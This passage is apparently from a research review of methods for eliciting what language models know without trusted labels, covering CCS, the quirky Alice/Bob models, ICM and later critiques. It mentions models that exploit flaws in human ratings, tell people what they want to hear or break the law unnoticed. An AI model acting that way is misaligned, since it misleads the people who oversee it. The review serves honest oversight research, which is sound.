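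CCS was also sensitive to how the questions were written. In a separate test on Mistral 7B, the researchers replaced the single question format with a mix of at least ten. The share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67 per cent to about zero, while the ordinary probe's share fell only from 87 to 83 per cent. Ending every question with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back to 52 per cent. With that ending, the simpler method recovered 67 per cent when trained on all questions, slightly more than the ordinary probe's 65 per cent. This suggests that unlabeled methods can gain from hard questions if the prompt makes truth stand out, though the evidence comes from one model.

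The most important limitation is that the researchers taught the models both sets of answers. The finetuning rewarded true answers for Alice and false ones for Bob, so a model had to keep the truth available and switch away from it when Bob's name appeared. A model trained on one person's flawed labels isn't taught to do this, and might just learn the mistakes. Also, few people believe Bob's rules, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe would find "what a human would say" in a model that learned it from ordinary text.

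#### Bob's name as a giveaway

Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that flags untrustworthy answers without correcting them. It learns what probe outputs across all layers normally look like on Alice's easy questions, then measures how unusual the outputs are on a new question. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that a detector could succeed at this task just by checking that the prompt doesn't contain the name "Alice". They gave each character 16 names instead of one and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the trusted examples. On Mistral 7B, detection improved on only one dataset and became much worse on many. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. This shortcut matters less for the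 probes, because the name in the prompt doesn't indicate whether a statement is true.

Johnston and colleagues found other flaws in the datasets. For questions about whether a city has more than 30,000 people, the answer is always yes for the easy cities, which are the largest, and always no for Alice's hard cities. The researchers also left out the finetuned models that never learned to treat the two characters differently, since these had no unusual behaviour to detect.

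### Buying better labels

In both test beds, easy questions have trusted labels and hard questions have none. In practice, developers can often pay an expert to label some hard questions. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how best to divide a budget between a few trusted labels and many weak ones.

The experiments used language tasks from OpenAI's experiments, with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. A trusted label costs one imaginary dollar and a weak label costs ten cents. The student trains on the weak labels first and then on the trusted ones. The table shows the best accuracy found for each budget and the mix of labels that produced it.

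| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that are weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a small budget, it is better to buy weak labels, because $65 buys 650 of them but only 65 trusted ones, and weak labels are right often enough to improve the student. After enough weak labels, the student stops improving, and the next dollar is better spent on trusted ones. With a large budget, it is best to buy only trusted labels. At $257, nine in ten labels are weak, but the money is split almost equally because nine weak labels cost 90 cents and one trusted label costs a dollar.

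With a labeling budget of $65, adding two weakly labeled examples to each prompt raised accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent, probably because the examples made the task more salient. With $257, it helped to use the trusted labels on the questions the student was least certain about. OpenAI's confidence loss made little difference, as in EleutherAI's replication.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On a broad test of knowledge, about a thousand trusted labels drew out most of what Llama 3 70B knew, but didn't do so reliably for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent accuracy with ten trusted labels, the fewest that OpenAI's finetuning service allowed. A model that already answers such questions well may need only a hint about the format, so this is weak evidence about knowledge that is hard to draw out.

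Of Burns's two projects, CCS uses no labels beyond the one bit needed to decide which of its groups is true, while weak-to-strong training spends the whole labeling budget on weak labels. Mallen and Belrose didn't test CCS, but their results suggest that spending everything on weak labels is best only when trusted labels are scarce or very expensive. Their costs exclude the 8,000 correct labels they used to train the supervisor, which is reasonable if the supervisor stands in for a person whose cheap labels already exist.

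Their trusted labels also cover the same kind of questions as the weak labels, including ones the supervisor gets wrong, so they can correct the supervisor's mistakes directly. Trusted labels for easy questions can't do this. ELK is about questions for which nobody can supply a trusted label, so a larger budget would only buy more labels for easier questions.

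## The 2025 return to training without labels

In June 2025, eighteen months after OpenAI's paper on weak supervisors, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method that uses no outside labels. A pretrained model labels a set of statements itself, and the researchers then finetune it on those labels. Burns and Leike were among the paper's 13 original authors, and Fabien Roger, who had criticized CCS in 2023, became a coauthor on a revised version in 2026.

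Weak labels did not replace label-free methods, even for Burns. Wen and colleagues describe their work as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which researchers ignore the weak human labels.

Wen and colleagues avoid human labels for much the same reasons as those in the CCS paper. Models can copy people's mistakes or exploit flaws in people's ratings. In their announcement, Wen and colleagues add that models might learn to tell people what they want to hear. In mathematics, developers can check a model's answers against known solutions, but most tasks have no such check.

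Wen and colleagues also think models often don't need human labels. They cite the CCS paper for the claim that pretrained models already represent concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so training only has to draw these out. The OpenAI team assumed much the same in 2023, but used weak labels to indicate which concept it wanted. ICM has to find the concept from unlabeled statements and a short description of the task.

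### Labels that predict one another

ICM gives a score to each possible way of labeling the statements "True" or "False". For a set of labeled statements D, the score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can guess each label from the others. The researchers hide one label, put the other statements and their labels in the prompt, and record the log probability the model gives the hidden label. They repeat this for every label and add up the results. I(D) counts logical contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

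This example uses the statements "5 + 5 = 8", "3 + 4 = 7" and "5 + 5 = 10", with the rule that two different answers to the same sum can't both be true. The table uses made-up probabilities and α = 1.

| 5 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Probability of each label, given the other two | P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | True | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.32 |
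| True | False | False | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | −1.07 | 0 | −1.07 |
| True | True | False | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | −3.32 | 0 | −3.32 |
| True | True | True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.15 | 2 | −2.15 |

The correct labels get the best score because they all follow one concept that the model knows. Labels that are right for one sum and wrong for the other are hard to guess from each other. Labeling everything "True" makes each label very easy to guess, since models tend to continue a repeated pattern, but it contradicts the rule. (The formula counts the contradictory pair once in each order, which is why I(D) is 2.)

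Reversing every correct label leaves the CCS loss unchanged. With ICM, researchers can tell which set of labels is the true one without already having correct labels, because the model's input includes the words "True" and "False" and the model has learned to predict how people use them.

The weight α matters a great deal. At α = 50, where Wen and colleagues usually start, the all-"True" labels in this example would outscore the correct ones, −9.7 to −15.8. They found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

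### Searching for the best labels

Trying every combination is impossible, since even 20 statements have over a million. ICM instead builds up the labels step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. It picks another statement, or returns to one it has already labeled, and assigns the label that the model finds more probable given the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for those two statements and keeps the one with the best score.
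4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less often for larger falls and later in the search.
5. When the search ends, the researchers finetune the pretrained model on the resulting labels.

Suppose the search has randomly labeled "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" as true, and the model then labels "5 + 5 = 10" as true. This contradicts the first label. The best combination of labels that removes the contradiction marks "5 + 5 = 8" as false and "5 + 5 = 10" as true, so adding a statement has corrected an earlier mistake.

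Accepting some worse labels keeps the search from getting stuck. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 points has about a 61 per cent chance of being accepted at the start, but only about 2 per cent after 1,000 steps. In one test on TruthfulQA, starting the search with all the labels wrong reduced its final accuracy only moderately.

ICM combines parts of Burns's two earlier projects. Like CCS, it uses logical consistency and no labels, and like the OpenAI experiments, it finetunes the model and works only if the desired concept is salient. But unlike CCS, it relies on the model's outputs, which Burns had wanted to avoid because they predict what people would write.

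This might still work if, as Burns argued in his 2022 essay, a good enough predictor will continue a list of correct answers with more correct answers. But ICM doesn't start from such a list, so the model's own labels could come to resemble those of a truthful author or those of an author who makes common human mistakes.

### Results without labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with pretrained Llama 3.1 models. The 8-billion-parameter model judged solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The 70-billion-parameter model judged answers to TruthfulQA questions, picked the more helpful and harmless of two chat responses, and guessed which of two blog posts a man had written.

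| Task | ICM | Training on correct labels | Training on human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Chat responses | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Gender of blog author | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

The researchers thought these results looked too good to be true. They reran the method on a copy of a dataset with the labels removed, and a co-author replicated the findings with separate code on a different model.

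The chat results are little evidence about knowledge that people lack, because the correct answer for each test pair was the majority vote of four people. Each human training label came from only one person, so ICM predicted the majority's preferences better than a model trained on individual judgments did.

TruthfulQA is more informative because popular belief and truth often differ on its questions. A model that repeated common misconceptions would do badly. But people have often corrected these misconceptions in writing, so a model that simulated a well-informed person could do very well.

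The gender task gives the best evidence that ICM can go beyond human judgment. Five hired annotators were right only about 60 per cent of the time, and a model that simulated their answers would do no better. Even so, the task may be closer to Burns's question about prime factors, where people don't know the answer, than to the hidden theft of the diamond, where they are sure of a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether any labels of similar accuracy would work as well. They flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched ICM's and found that ICM's own labels gave substantially better results. In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, random errors did less harm than a weak supervisor's errors. ICM's labels may work better because their errors are ones the model would make anyway, so learning from them doesn't pull the model away from what it already represents.

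#### Poems about the sun

To show where ICM fails, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They generated pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and asked the model which was better. ICM did no better than guessing because the model had no information about this preference.

A single trusted label wouldn't fully specify the rule either, but a few dozen might. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to describe what they want and check that the model has understood it. They suggest that people write an assistant's principles and then use ICM to label which responses follow them.

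#### Training a chat assistant

The researchers also used ICM to train reward models for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Long conversations don't fit into one prompt, so in the later version they divided the data into parts, finetuned a model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the remaining part.

In a 2025 paper whose claims changed between versions, Wen and colleagues reported that a reward model trained without human labels was 75.0 per cent accurate on a standard benchmark, compared with 72.2 per cent for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. An assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with the first reward model won 60 per cent of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart, as judged by another Claude reward model.

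The revised paper used the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet and found that the two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code. Among reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet, the one trained on 5,000 human-labeled pairs did better on average than the one trained by ICM. ICM's advantage was clearest when human labels were scarce. With 5,000 unlabeled pairs, ICM did 6 per cent better than training on 512 human labels.

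### Does mutual predictability single out the truth?

Wen and colleagues acknowledge the objection by DeepMind's researchers that many features besides knowledge satisfy a consistency rule, and they reply that mutual predictability addresses it. Mutual predictability does rule out labels with no pattern that the model can recognize. But labels that follow one person's opinions also predict each other, provided the model can represent that person's views. A simple rule such as "true if the text ends in Banana" might be even easier to infer from examples than the truth.

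*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to favour coherent answers. It treats the most coherent set of answers as the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model. For example, a set of labels with a probability of 1 in 8 under the model takes three bits to describe, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Preferring short descriptions can prevent a model from overfitting a small number of trusted labels. However, a widespread human mistake may also have a short description under a model trained on human text.

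Later experiments weakened the case that mutual predictability was what made ICM work. A researcher commenting on the forum post for *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reported that a probe based on the same idea worked remarkably well in several standard tests. Follow-up work showed that CCS did about as well in such tests. This is probably because both methods look for a direction that separates two groups of statements by a wide margin, which CCS does through its confidence term. The researcher, who was mentoring the follow-up work, became more skeptical that mutual predictability was essential.

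When asked whether ICM was meant to solve ELK, the same researcher said that it, like CCS, addresses the average-case version of the problem. Their enthusiasm would depend on results from tests where a model knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else. None of the four tasks clearly creates that situation.

### Much simpler methods come close

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered. Even putting randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed between 53 and 93 per cent of the performance gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labeled examples. Even with random labels, the examples show the model what kind of task it faces and how to answer. For chat responses, one randomly labeled example was nearly as good as several correctly labeled ones.

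Two parts of ICM, enforcing logical consistency and bootstrapping, explained most of the remaining improvement. Bootstrapping here means putting a model's answers into its next prompt as examples, whereas OpenAI used a chain of increasingly large models. Together, the two parts recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap with prompts, and 91 to 99 per cent when the researchers also finetuned the model.

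If random labels can close over half the gap, much of that gap reflects a model's uncertainty about the task and not knowledge that is difficult to draw out. This doesn't make the original results wrong, but it makes ICM's high scores on these datasets weak evidence of how it would do on harder problems.

The advantage of correct labels also returned with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for mathematics and chat from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by around 10 points. The simple unlabeled methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell almost to chance. The researchers think training on so many correct labels teaches a model new things as well as eliciting what it already knows. They did not test ICM itself on the larger training sets.

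#### A leak in the consistency rule

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA experiment. The paper says its consistency rule forbids two different answers from both being true, but in practice the rule used the correct labels to decide which answers had to receive the same label.

For instance, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all wrong. The rule forced the method to label all four true or all four false. A model that correctly labelled London false would therefore also label Saint Petersburg false, even if it had learned nothing about that city. The 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA may therefore be too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

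The gender result also looks less impressive. Wen and colleagues reported about 65 per cent accuracy when they asked the model directly, but Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75 per cent, perhaps because they used a different prompt. Correct examples raised this to only about 78 per cent. The model already beat human annotators by a wide margin without any special method, so ICM had little hidden knowledge to uncover.

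Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On chat responses, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to 46 before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65 per cent and gradually fell to 60. The ICM team confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers described similar problems. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would require correct labels. OpenAI had the same problem when its student models began to copy their supervisors' mistakes.

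### Tests with misleading features

Roger and several of the same researchers then built datasets meant to be harder for label-free methods. Their paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), tested CCS, several kinds of prompting, and the simpler method that finds the direction of greatest variation within pairs. It used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. It also tested easy-to-hard generalization by training a probe on correct labels for simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

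In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, picked at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. It usually changed by less than 5 points when they added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense. Cluster-Norm, which had worked for random words, made no appreciable difference when the prompt mentioned the professor.

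This is the closest of the new tests to the human simulator, but it has the same weakness as the earlier experiments that stated Alice's opinion in the prompt. An honest model unsure of the answer might also reasonably trust a professor, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a method has found a human's answer instead of the model's knowledge.

Real political statements caused a different failure. The prompt asked whether statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact were correct, and accuracy in the data was unrelated to political leaning. Every method except one that combined many probes still sorted the statements more by whether they were left-wing than by whether they were true. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping sorted them by toxicity about as much as by explicitness, or more.

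These results support the earlier criticism that unlabeled methods find whatever is most salient. The test shows that a method can miss the truth, but not that the method has found a human simulator, because political leaning differs from what a human would say is true.

### When nearly all the examples are alike

CCS assumes that about half the answers in its data are right. Real data may be far less balanced. Most computer code, for example, is harmless. In the worst case, the truth of a text is perfectly tied to its last word. This happens if every proposed answer in the training data is wrong, because all the texts ending in "Yes" are then false and all those ending in "No" are true. Subtracting the average activations could then remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word.

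Canavan and colleagues were surprised that CCS did as well or better when all the mathematics solutions in its training data were wrong. It did significantly worse when they were all correct. The researchers do not explain the difference.

The researchers then tried a more realistic problem, spotting malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. It was not trained on the command data, so the imbalance couldn't affect it.

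Even balanced data gave poor results on this task. In their later summary, Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to other salient features, such as sequence length. The test concerns rare dangers more than human error, and it doesn't include cases where a person's answer predictably differs from the truth.

### Questions with no correct answer

A good method should also indicate when a model has no answer. To test this, the researchers mixed mathematics problems with political claims about how things should be, which have no objectively correct label. They wanted scores near the extremes for mathematics and near the middle for politics.

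They measured this by the share of the variation in all the scores that came from variation within the mathematics scores:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Here G is the set of mathematics scores and X is an equal mixture of mathematics and political scores. If the mathematics scores are evenly split between −1 and 1 and the political scores are all 0, the result is 100 per cent. If the political scores are also evenly split between −1 and 1, the result is 50 per cent.

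Every method scored below 60 per cent, although some distinguished correct from incorrect mathematics well. A few had mostly learned to separate mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions and labeled all the liberal ones as correct.

That result is relevant to the human simulator because the model gave confident verdicts where there was no fact to know. The method selects only for answers that are consistent and predictable, and the liberal answers were both. But the result doesn't show which answer the method would produce if the model knew a fact and people disagreed with it. It is also a reason for caution about Burns's 50/50 test, because the model's confidence here was not a sign of knowledge.

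### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained probes on easy labeled questions and hard unlabeled ones together, hoping the labels would exclude irrelevant features while the unlabeled questions kept the probe relevant to the hard task. They also combined the predictions of up to 256 probes, in case one of the less salient directions was the right one. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably. For instance, the combination of probes that avoided political leaning still failed on the online comments.

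The researchers did not test finetuning or weak-to-strong methods, so the results do not show whether weak labels would have done better. They also acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with political opinions is unrealistic. The original ICM might behave differently from bootstrapping, but its score also rewards any predictable set of answers.

In a discussion of the simpler methods, a reader of Shrivastava and colleagues' post worried that developers would add training data for each known failure and consider the problem solved. One of the researchers replied that a technique that solved 90 per cent of the problem would still be valuable, provided it also worked on difficult tests that other people had built. Developers would have to rely on such tests for a use like detecting an AI that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice, because they would have no correct labels for the real task.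 Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail undetected until it caused a catastrophe.
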